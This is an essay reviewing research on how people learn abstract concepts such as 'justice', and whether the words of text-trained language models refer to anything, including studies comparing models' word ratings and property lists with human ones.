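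Some researchers focus on interoception, the sense of one's own heartbeat, breathing and other internal states. *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge* (Barca, Diana and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rated how difficult words were while keeping track of their heartbeat. This made abstract words seem more difficult relative to concrete ones, possibly because attending to the heart and understanding abstract words draw on the same limited resource.

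Mancano and Papagno (2025), in *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception*, tested the connection between abstract concepts and interoception, the sensing of signals from inside the body. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the anterior insula, a brain region that processes these signals, in 25 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer had 15 minutes of stimulation on the left side and 15 on the right, plus sham sessions in which a wooden block kept the current from reaching the brain. After each session, the volunteers silently counted their heartbeats and chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, such as "offence" or "friendship" for "crime". The results suggested that the right insula is involved in both sensing the heartbeat and processing the emotional and social content of words.

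This experiment provides stronger evidence than a scan, which shows only that a region is active. But one region can have two separate functions, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand "crime" partly by sensing their hearts. Counting heartbeats is also an imperfect measure of interoception. Barca and colleagues, who use the same task, acknowledge that people's beliefs about their heart rate can influence the count.

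### Other people's words

*The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words* sets out the main claims of a theory that Anna Borghi and colleagues call "words as social tools". The theory holds that all concepts rest on perception and action, but that abstract ones depend more on language because people learn them differently. A child can look at a book while hearing "book", but with an abstract word she may have nothing so definite to look at, so she relies more on what people say. The theory therefore predicts that differences between languages will affect abstract concepts more than concrete ones.

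For *Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life* (2022), Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues filmed eight children playing with their mothers every two weeks from 12 to 24 months of age. The children gradually used more words that referred to something beyond the here and now, with the biggest changes between 12 and 15 months and between 22 and 24 months. Growth is much greater later in childhood. *Effects of Emotional Valence and Concreteness on Children's Recognition Memory* reports that abstract words make up under 10% of the words children know at age 4 and over 40% at age 12, with the fastest growth between 7 and 8. Most children can follow quite long explanations by that age, so the timing fits the theory. But children learn every word from other people, even concrete ones like "book", so timing alone can't show that explanations matter more for abstract words.

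Borghi's theory also implies that abstract words activate the motor system of the mouth more than concrete words do, as Mazzuca, Lugli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Abstract, emotional and concrete concepts and the activation of mouth-hand effectors*. This activation would suggest that people draw on their experience of speaking, but we would learn little from it about what the words mean, because someone trying to understand a difficult word may just be repeating it under their breath.

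Utsumi objects that the theory doesn't explain how conversation gives an abstract word its meaning. The property lists also seem to count against it, since social situations made up only 7.8% of the answers. But the theory is mainly about how people learn, and what they learn in conversation need not be social. Most of us learned about planets from other people, for example.

The philosopher Guy Dove gives language a larger role. He thinks that people who have learned a language use it to think as well as to communicate, and that it supplies some of the content of their abstract concepts. Most people's knowledge of mortgages, for example, is largely what they have heard and can say about them. Lenci and colleagues point out that one could call hearing and speaking bodily experiences, but they think this is surely not enough to make abstract words embodied. Dove can accept this, because he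 doesn't claim that all content comes from the body. Friedrich and colleagues report that hybrid views, which combine bodily experience with other kinds of representation, are now the most widely accepted. But Dove's view brings back Harnad's dictionary problem, because enough of the words people use to talk about mortgages, such as "house" and "pay", must get their content from something other than language.

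### Children who have difficulty with language

If children rely on language more to learn abstract words than concrete ones, children who struggle with language should find abstract words especially hard. Vigliocco, Ponari and Norbury (2017), in *The Role of Linguistic Information in Learning Abstract Words*, tested this with 18 children aged 8 to 13 diagnosed with language impairment. When asked to define words, these children averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, while other children of the same age averaged 1.63. They told real words from invented ones correctly 72% of the time, compared with 85% for the other children. But neither gap was significantly larger for abstract words than for concrete ones. Ponari, Norbury and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Abstract Words and Concepts*, report the same pattern and conclude that language matters for learning all kinds of words but does not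 play a primary role in learning abstract ones.

This result is a problem for Borghi and Dove, and it fits the view of Kousta and colleagues that feelings give children another way to learn abstract concepts. I would not put much weight on it, though, because a moderate extra difficulty could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 18.

The low scores for definitions also left little room for abstract words to score worse. Children with a language impairment still hear and use a great deal of language.

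Lorusso, Burigo and colleagues (2017) found contrary evidence in *Learning and Using Abstract Words*. They compared stories told by people with Down syndrome, who have particular difficulty with language, and by people with Williams syndrome, whose difficulties are mainly visual and spatial. Those with Down syndrome used a larger proportion of concrete words than those with Williams syndrome or typically developing people. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because a person can know an abstract word and still avoid it when telling a story.

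A computer simulation suggests that abstract words would be hard to learn even in ideal conditions. *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?* (2026) describes neural networks, modelled on the brain, that were shown abstract and concrete words equally often, each time with something the word could refer to. The networks used the same learning process for both kinds of word, but still learned the abstract ones later. In this simulation, language adds a feature that the instances share, much as a child hears the same sound "good" each time. A learner can infer from the shared label that these instances belong together, but not whether a new case belongs with them.

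### Good as up

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that people understand abstract concepts through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. English speakers talk of high standards and low tricks, and say that their spirits rise or sink. Lakoff and Johnson took such phrases as signs of how people think, and concluded that people understand good as up. The metaphors start from regularities that everyone meets early in life. For example, a pile gets taller as one adds to it, which connects "more" with "up".

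*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on these connections. After reading a word like "god", people are quicker to notice something in the upper part of a screen, and after "devil", in the lower part. Right-handed people associate good with the right side and bad with the left, while left-handed people do the opposite. English phrases such as "right-hand man" can't explain this difference, because left-handers hear them as often as anyone. The finding suggests that which hand people use more easily affects which side they associate with good.

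However, a learner can't tell which things are good just by associating good with up, since high crime rates are bad. A child also needs some idea of good before she can connect it with height, and Kousta and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether metaphors create abstract concepts or only add structure to concepts people already have. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that height gives people a way to think about one thing being better than another.

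Understanding metaphors about bodily movement may not require the body's movement system either. *The experiential basis of concepts* (2026) cites patients who still understand such metaphors despite damage to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

### A well-known experiment that failed to replicate

The action-sentence compatibility effect was for years one of the best-known pieces of evidence for embodied cognition. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had people judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People responded faster when their movement matched the one in the sentence, such as moving the hand towards the body for "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, compared with an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. *Spatial and Motor Aspects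 in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* notes that the original study found the effect for abstract sentences as well as concrete ones, which made it look like evidence that even abstract language engages the body.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 people in the final analysis (*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*). No laboratory found a reliable effect. The researchers had declared in advance that any effect under 2.5% of the response time would be negligible, and the estimate for native English speakers was within about 0.6% of zero.

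Körner and colleagues, who also include Glenberg, reply that the effect is real but small and depends on timing. In a meta-analysis they cite, matching movements were faster after a short delay and slower after a long one. They speculate that some of Morey and colleagues' participants responded early and others late, so the opposite effects cancelled out. This is possible, and they point to two separate clusters of participants in most of the laboratories. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and a theory that allows an effect in either direction is hard to refute.

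Körner and colleagues also cite the successful experiments by Günther and colleagues on concepts learned from text alone. One invented word, "mende", meant a head with implanted electrodes for some participants and an artificial foot for others. Both are easy to picture, so even a reliable effect would be little evidence about abstract concepts such as "justice".

Morey and colleagues don't regard their result as a refutation of embodied cognition, since other behavioural experiments and brain recordings support it. But the result does remove a prominent piece of evidence that the body helps people understand abstract sentences. Friedrich and colleagues argue more broadly that Barsalou's theory and metaphor theory became very detailed before there was evidence for the details, which makes the theories' central claims hard to test.

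### Which theory suits which words

Abstract words differ greatly, and the theories may be right about different ones. Harpaintner and colleagues grouped their abstract nouns by the answers people gave. The largest group had 131 nouns, including "observation" and "fitness", and 45.9% of the answers for this group concerned the senses or movement. Barsalou's theory fits these nouns well, because each has typical scenes that a person can re-enact.

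A second group had 113 nouns, including "nightmare", "argument" and "criticism". Inner states and emotions made up 43.7% of the answers, and social situations made up 11.5%, more than twice their share in either of the other groups. The emotion account works best for "nightmare", which names something frightening, and for early words such as "happy". Borghi's theory is more useful for "criticism" and for words like "penalty" that depend on social rules somebody usually has to explain.

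Verbal associations made up 50.8% of the answers for the smallest group, which contained 42 nouns, including "theory" and "dignity". These nouns fit Dove's view best. Metaphor seems most useful for concepts that involve order or degree, such as time. Körner and colleagues describe a study of 97 signs for time in Uruguayan Sign Language, in which signs that place events in the past or future mostly used the line running from behind the signer to in front.

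When Harpaintner and colleagues grouped the nouns by sensory answers alone, "beauty" was among the 62 with the most visual answers. People evidently think of beautiful things they have seen, but those things needn't look alike. The case for an early basis in feeling is strongest for "good", although feeling can't settle whether it is good to take a brother's biscuit. Truth has no typical look, and it has no typical feeling either, since people can hate a truth and enjoy a lie. Barsalou can appeal to the experience of checking a thought against the world, and Dove to what people learn to say about truth, but emotion and the metaphor of height don't help much to explain it.

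## Whether words refer for a system trained mainly on text

A child can learn the word "unfair" from seeing a cake divided, from her own feelings and from her brother's protests, whereas a language model learns mostly from text. The model can still write that a verdict was a miscarriage of justice. That sentence may be about justice, or it may be about justice only to its readers, just as a cloud shaped like a camel is connected to camels only by the people who see it.

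In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers thought that a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone. Reference is narrower than understanding. A word refers if it stands for something in the world, and it might do so even if whatever produced it understands nothing.

### Harnad's argument and the octopus

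Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, makes the case against models in a dialogue with one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner can ground a word through a description only if the words in the description are already grounded for that learner.
2. So every chain of descriptions has to end in words that the learner grounded directly, by recognising things and doing something with them.
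3. A model trained only on text has grounded no words directly.
4. So it has no grounded words at all, including the ones it can define perfectly.

A dictionary's words depend for their grounding on what its lexicographers could recognise and do, and Harnad thinks a model's words depend in the same way on the people who wrote its training data. A model with no grounded words of its own can still give one to a person, for example by explaining "Schadenfreude" to someone who knows what glee and misfortune are.

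The steps follow from one another, and the third is hard to deny for a system that has only ever received text. But the conclusion is about grounding, which Harnad defines by what the learner can recognise and do. To conclude that the model's word "justice" doesn't refer to justice, he needs another premise, that a word refers only if whoever uses it has grounded it. His critics mostly attack this premise.

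Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. A bear later attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the deception to fail at this point, because the octopus has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

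*Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) extends the octopus story with two more islanders, who talk only about fighting bears with sticks. After listening to them for long enough, the octopus could give excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. Most people couldn't give such advice, but nobody concludes that they don't know what "stick" means, so good answers are a poor test of reference. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. Many readers will still feel that the octopus's messages are empty, but they need an argument for this.

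### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that meaning comes from conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and uses that connects a concept with others, and that a word can have meaning without referring to anything. Part of the role of "justice" is that punishing an innocent person is unjust, that a bribed judge is unlikely to deliver justice, and that victims of injustice are owed something. Learning this doesn't require anyone to point at anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as concepts that people don't ground directly in perception either, and whose connections with other concepts a model can learn from text.

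On this view, a model that only learned to predict the next token could still have meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers can't settle whether a model has meanings from its training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi (2024) uses Church encoding, a technique from logic, to explain how relations could be enough. There, "two" is the instruction to do something twice, and "three" is the instruction to do it three times. Carrying out one after the other does the thing five times, so the instructions behave as numbers do even though neither points to a number.

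The evidence for conceptual roles in models often consists of similarities between vectors, which correlate with people's judgments of how similar two words are. This evidence is insufficient because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. "Justice" and "injustice" may have similar vectors, yet what follows from one is often the opposite of what follows from the other. Researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to inference by checking whether it draws the right conclusions from each word.

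It is harder to show that a role within language is enough to give a word meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) considers the word "and", which should be the easiest case for the theory. Its role consists of two rules. One may infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* and *B* as separate premises, and either part from "*A* and *B*". The paper grants that these rules give "and" its meaning for us and that a model's sentences conform to them. It argues that the model's "and" is still meaningless because meaning depends on intentions that models lack.

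A word's role also doesn't settle what it refers to, as Putnam's reshuffled cat and cherry showed. His better-known example is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water" while talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning. But if they do, a model's word "justice" could be meaningful in their sense even if we don't know whether it refers to justice.

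### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think reference is easier to achieve than most people suppose. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he has still said something false about him, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

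Luke can use "Peano" to refer to Peano even though he has never met him, couldn't pick him out, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is true of someone else. Following Kripke and Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this to the word's history, since Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, partly because she defers to people who know trees.

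A model's training text has this history too. Harnad's missing premise would then be false, since the speaker's own abilities don't determine what the word refers to. But this applies to the model only if it belongs to the community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does.

The main doubt is whether language models have the intentions that reference requires. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that one expression can often stand for several things, and only the speaker's intention determines which. If somebody writes "I'll meet you at the bank", their intention determines whether they mean a riverbank or a financial institution. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be a plan to talk about whatever fits one's beliefs, because someone whose only belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel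 can still refer to Peano. A weaker requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as one's community does. Small children seem to meet this requirement, though they couldn't explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, and warn against holding them to a higher standard than children.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text that he controls with his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably accept that he can refer to Peano. The example is persuasive, but people may accept Izzy as a speaker because he has a human brain and apparently wants to leave, not because of the history of his words.

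The argument also works best for names and words for natural kinds. The history of "Peano" leads back to one man, and botanists can settle what counts as an elm. But there is no group of experts to whom everyone defers about "justice", a word whose history leads back to lawsuits, sermons and family quarrels among people who disagreed about what was just. The philosopher Steffen Koch has suggested ways to extend the causal theory from names to terms for natural and social kinds. Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial.

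Still, it is hard to say what "justice" refers to even when people use the word, and for the same reasons. If something fixes the reference of Ana's "justice", perhaps the reasons people have for blaming one another, then a model that belongs to her community could inherit that reference. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't depend on identifying what fixes it.

### A function that makes error possible

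Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in the model's internal states. They also think Harnad's solution is incomplete, because connecting the word "dog" with a stored image of a dog links one representation to another without explaining what makes the image about dogs.

On their account, a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because carrying that information isn't its function. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart can fail at it. Likewise, some neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

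Models meet the first condition indirectly. People who live in the world wrote the text, and their writing carries traces of what they saw and did. Most of us rely on other people's contact with the world in the same way when we talk about enriched uranium, which we have never been near. We also learn about democracy largely from other people, and seeing a parliament building would add little. A text-only model, though, depends on other people's contact with the world for everything.

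The second condition is harder to meet. Predicting the next token seems to give a model a function only within language. If the original text said that Peano proved incompleteness, the correct name, "Gödel", counts as an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond mainly by pointing to the later training that rewards good responses. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable and strengthens the internal states that helped produce them. Those states persist because they carried information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model with such states can still make mistakes, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

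More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text is sometimes enough for reference. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello. It developed directions in its activation space that represent whether a square holds the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When the researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Tracking the board is more efficient than memorising sequences of moves. But Othello has strict rules and a definite position after each move, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier. A discussion of whether a tax is just, for example, has no comparable rules or definite state for a model to track.

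Because functions depend on history, the theory implies that if an untrained model had the same weights as ChatGPT by chance, it would give the same answers, but they would refer to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this strange consequence. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the two models should have the same meanings, since the internal states of each are related to one another in the same way.

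Grindrod objects that the later training is a marginal adjustment, and that it would be odd if so small a change determined whether a model's words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a procedure can add little to a model's ability and still introduce a new standard of success. This seems right, since simple organisms have states that represent things, so representation doesn't require impressive performance.

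*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious difficulty. It concludes that the first stage of training produces states that represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects these states towards human beliefs. If all the people judging a model's answers believe that bulls hate the colour red, they will reward the model for agreeing, so a state that tracks their beliefs will earn more reward than one that tracks bulls. For many factual questions, developers can reduce the problem by using well-informed judges or by checking answers against measurements, but they have no such check for "justice". The model's internal state for "justice" might have the function of tracking what people like the judges call just. The model's word would then refer to those people's opinions, and it couldn't be used to say that all of them are wrong.

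### Gubelmann's attempt to dissolve the problem

Gubelmann thinks the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. In his view, it arises only if we assume that words get their meaning by being matched with things, or that thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols, as in Fodor's "language of thought". He rejects the first assumption and sees no reason to apply the second to language models.

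He proposes norms of use in place of matching, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. English speakers have conventions for using "this is a dog" to make a claim, but none for using "tkr br drkg" for anything. These norms leave patterns in what people write. A model can pick up the patterns and infer the norms, which on this theory are the meanings.

Gubelmann's case against inner symbols is weaker now than when he made it in 2024. Fodor introduced these symbols to explain how people can produce endlessly many sentences and reason systematically. Gubelmann found no solid evidence that models could do the first and thought them poor at the second. Models have since become far better at reasoning, so they now do more of what Fodor's symbols were meant to explain. Gubelmann says he would have to reconsider if researchers found decisive reasons to attribute such symbols to models.

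Explaining meaning by norms doesn't remove the need for contact with the world either. One norm for "this is a dog" is that you shouldn't say it while pointing at a cat, and a speaker needs some way of perceiving the cat to follow that norm. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even inferentialism, the theory that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it supports, needs links from perception to language and from language to action.

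Gubelmann's account is more convincing for "justice", because the norms for using that word are largely about what else the speaker must accept. Someone who calls a law unjust but sees nothing wrong with keeping it in force has misused the word or wasn't serious. Text contains plenty of arguments about such commitments, but inferring what a speaker is committed to isn't the same as being committed. If Ana calls a law unjust, her friends can remind her of it next week and expect her to sign a petition against the law. It is less clear what anyone could expect of a model that wrote the same sentence in a conversation it can no longer access.

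### "Justice" compared with "red"

People learn "red" by seeing red things, which a text-only model can't do. They learn "justice" mostly from talk, and the model is trained on an enormous amount of that. So the model might seem closer to a person in how it learns "justice" than in how it learns "red".

Harnad disagrees. In the dialogue, he raised the familiar claim that words like "democracy" can't be grounded in the senses. GPT-4 suggested that text-only systems have some indirect grounding and so can handle abstract concepts. Harnad replied that a definition helps only if the words in it are already grounded for the person reading it, and that no words are grounded for GPT-4. In his blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he responds to a reader who thinks models are grounded through other people's experience, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad argues that blind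 people connect what they hear with things they have perceived and done themselves. They need only enough direct experience to ground a basic vocabulary, which he puts at around 1,000 words based on his work on dictionaries.

This is a consistent answer, but it changes what the model is supposed to lack. Its trouble with "justice" would come from the words people use to explain what is unjust, such as "take", "hurt" and "want", rather than from anything particular to justice. A text-only model encounters a few things directly, such as commas and sentences, and can learn to recognise and produce them. Harnad could accept that the words for these things are grounded for the model without weakening his argument much, because those words aren't enough to explain injustice.

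If a word's history in a community is instead enough for it to refer, a model that belongs to the community can refer equally well with "red" and "justice". If meaning is conceptual role, the model does better with "justice", because that word's role depends less on seeing. The model can learn that scarlet is a kind of red and that nothing is red and green all over, but it misses the part of the role of "red" that comes from seeing the color.

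On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, there may be a clearer case that a text-only model's "red" refers than that its "justice" does, even though the model has never seen a colour. Raters can check whether ripe tomatoes are red, so training can reward a model for getting the colour right, but they have no independent way to check whether an inheritance tax is just.

### What images and action change

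Most leading models now learn from images as well as text. Harnad's dialogue treats GPT-4 as if it had only words, although *The Vector Grounding Problem* lists it among the models also trained on images. His third premise therefore needs restating for such models. Images alone wouldn't satisfy him, because he requires the ability to recognise things in the world and act on them. In *Vector Grounding?*, he says that an autonomous robot that learned to do this with the things named by at least a minimal set of words "would have a shot at it", provided it could do nearly everything people can.

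In 1980, Searle considered a robot whose camera supplies the symbols entering the Chinese Room, and said that the man inside still wouldn't understand them. Gubelmann mentions this as a generally accepted reason for thinking that extra senses don't solve the problem. Harnad replies that a person can carry out a program by hand, and so show that running it doesn't bring understanding. But he argues that nobody can become the robot by following its program, because seeing and grasping are physical processes and not just computation.

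For Piantadosi and Hill, images and actions add relations to a network that could already carry meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen don't require them, though a system that works alongside people may look more like a member of their community. Coelho Mollo and Millière think everything depends on what the training rewards, and reach different verdicts on systems that look alike from outside:

| System | What the training does | What it adds to reference, on their account |
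|---|---|---|
| CLIP | matches images with captions | probably nothing, since success depends only on the match |
| Flamingo and LLaVA | connect an image network to a finished language model | nothing beyond what the language model already had |
| SayCan | leaves a language model unchanged and uses it to plan a robot's movements | nothing |
| RT-2 | retrains a model on images and text to choose movements that achieve a goal | states that track whatever matters for success |

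In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics fit the last description. Their training connects perception and action with success, so some internal states persist because they help the robot achieve results in the world.

This kind of training helps ground "red" much more than "justice". A robot told to fetch the red cup fails if it brings the blue one, whatever anyone thinks about colours. A robot could also learn to cut a cake into equal slices, but physical feedback can't show it whether equal slices are fair when one child has had no lunch. If it learns from the children's complaints, it may end up tracking what stops the complaining rather than what is fair. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly "alien", and don't match human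 concepts even though people wrote the training data. A robot whose "fair" meant "nobody complained" would be a mild example, and the mismatch might go unnoticed as long as the hungriest child also complained the loudest.

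## How language models' abstract concepts compare with people's

Researchers look for differences between models' concepts and people's by giving models the tasks that psychologists give people and comparing the answers over hundreds or thousands of words. This doesn't require settling whether a model's words refer to anything. Two of these studies seem to conflict. One found that models' answers match people's best on the aspects of meaning that depend least on the senses, which suggests that models can learn abstract concepts well from text. The other found that models and people give very different answers when asked to list what they associate with abstract nouns.

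### Rating words on named dimensions

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four 2023 models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with published ratings by people. Seven of the rated dimensions are not specifically about the senses, including valence, arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), concreteness and imageability (how easily a word brings a picture to mind). Six more measure how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, and five cover actions with the hands, legs and other parts of the body. The models got nearly the same instructions as the human raters, but they kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers changed the question to how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

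OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text alone and GPT-4 on text and images. The table shows how closely their ratings correlate with people's. The last three rows come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
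| imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, and more about some dimensions than others. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had students rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. On average, a student's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.47 for movement. Low agreement between models and people about movement could therefore be partly due to noise in the human ratings.

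Xu and colleagues checked whether noise could explain this by comparing how well a model agrees with one person to how well two people agree with each other. Across four models and seven non-sensory dimensions, they found no evidence in 16 of 28 comparisons that the model did worse than a second person. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. So noise doesn't explain the whole pattern.

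Ambiguity may explain some of it, because the words in this study appeared without a sentence, and a rater had to decide whether "table" meant a piece of furniture or rows of data. Trott and Bergen found that ratings of isolated words probably reflect the dominant meaning. When GPT-4 rated words in sentences, its ratings matched people's reasonably well.

Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to training on images. GPT-4 improved more on dimensions that people's ratings tie more closely to vision, and this relationship accounts for about 70% of the variation in the gains across dimensions. For Google's models, Gemini (text and images) and PaLM (text only), it accounts for about 26%. But the companies disclosed little about how else the models differ, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of images. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality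 of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) also ask how much information about sensory experience language already carries. If it carries a lot, a text-only model could also learn to rate concepts well on sensory dimensions.

In newer models, the order that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 no longer holds for the senses, although it still does for movement. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. The six best commercial models had average correlations with people of 0.84 to 0.89 for the senses, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for emotion, thought and other inner or evaluative dimensions. For movement, their scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Qwen3 8B, a fairly small text-only model, scored 0.81 for the senses, while a model of the same size and family that also handles images scored only 0.30.

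Their result is also weaker evidence about abstract concepts than it may seem. They sorted dimensions rather than words into sensory and non-sensory, so the high score for valence covers "flower" as well as "justice". In the 2023 version, GPT-4's median correlation across all dimensions was lower for the more abstract half of the words (0.56) than for the more concrete half (0.65). In the published version, they found no clear overall effect of concreteness. The models were good at predicting how pleasant people find the word "justice", but this doesn't show that they had a better concept of justice than of flowers.

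### Listing what comes to mind

In property generation, respondents must choose what to mention, whereas in a rating task the researcher chooses the dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues used their 21 models to repeat Harpaintner and colleagues' property generation study, with English translations of 293 of the 296 German nouns. They asked the models for four associations, situations or properties that came to mind as spontaneously as possible. Each model answered ten times for every noun, to match the ten people who responded to each noun in the original study.

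The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to sort the answers into the original four categories. To check its labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 2,077 answers. Their labels matched each other on 68.9% of the answers, and the model's labels matched the human ones on 67.2%. So the sorting is hard even for people, but replacing the model's labels with human ones changed the main score by only about 0.01.

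Three of the strongest models from early 2026 divided their answers as follows:

| | Senses and movement | Inner states and emotions | Social situations | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 33.7% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 47.9% |

The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less than half as often as people did, and verbal associations much more often. The other two categories were close to the human figures. But a model could give the right number of sensory answers overall and still give them for the wrong nouns, so the researchers also compared the answers noun by noun. For a noun *w* and a category *c*, let *h*(*w*, *c*) be the share of people's answers in that category and *m*(*w*, *c*) the model's share. The main score is

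score = the average, over the four categories, of the correlation between *h*(*w*, *c*) and *m*(*w*, *c*) across all nouns

This score doesn't depend on how often a model uses a category overall. A model that mentioned feelings exactly half as often as people for every noun would still have a perfect correlation for feelings. A low score means the model mentions a category, such as feelings, sights or friends, for different nouns than people do.

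The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. Larger models did no better. Qwen3 8B came within 0.002 of the best score, and the largest of three Gemma 3 models came last of all 21. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than to people's.

Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would agree at about 0.97, which they treat as the ceiling. This looks rather high, because the experiment had only ten people per noun. A second experiment had about 30 people per word, which should normally give less noisy averages, but its ceiling, calculated directly from individual answers, was 0.92. The two experiments also used different words and categories, so the comparison is imperfect. Even if the true ceiling were 0.75, it would be twice the best model's score.

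The second experiment used a different task, from a study by Kelly and colleagues. People gave clues from which a partner could guess the word, and were told not to list whatever came to mind. The categories also differed, for example by separating clues about situations from clues about thoughts and feelings. On 235 abstract words, the best model scored 0.37. The low scores in the first experiment are therefore unlikely to have come only from an invitation to associate freely.

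The models also did poorly on the 119 concrete words in this experiment, scoring between 0.36 and 0.53, again with a ceiling of 0.92. Models choose different properties from people for both kinds of word, and the difference is greater for abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

### How good ratings and poor lists can go together

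The same 21 models did much better at rating than at listing. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 over the 14 dimensions, with a ceiling of 0.87. The rating task used different words from the listing task, including many concrete ones, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the tasks on the 93 nouns they share and on three matching categories. In that comparison, the models averaged 0.58 for ratings, or 78% of the 0.74 ceiling, and 0.31 for lists, or 32% of the 0.97 ceiling.

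These results are compatible because the tasks measure different things. Someone who describes a piano may mention keys, music and a concert hall but not its weight, even though she would immediately say yes if a friend asked whether pianos are heavy. Her description included only what she thought worth mentioning, which was less than she knew. Similarly, a model can rate "dignity" as closely related to emotion when asked about emotion directly, and still not mention emotion in any of its four answers.

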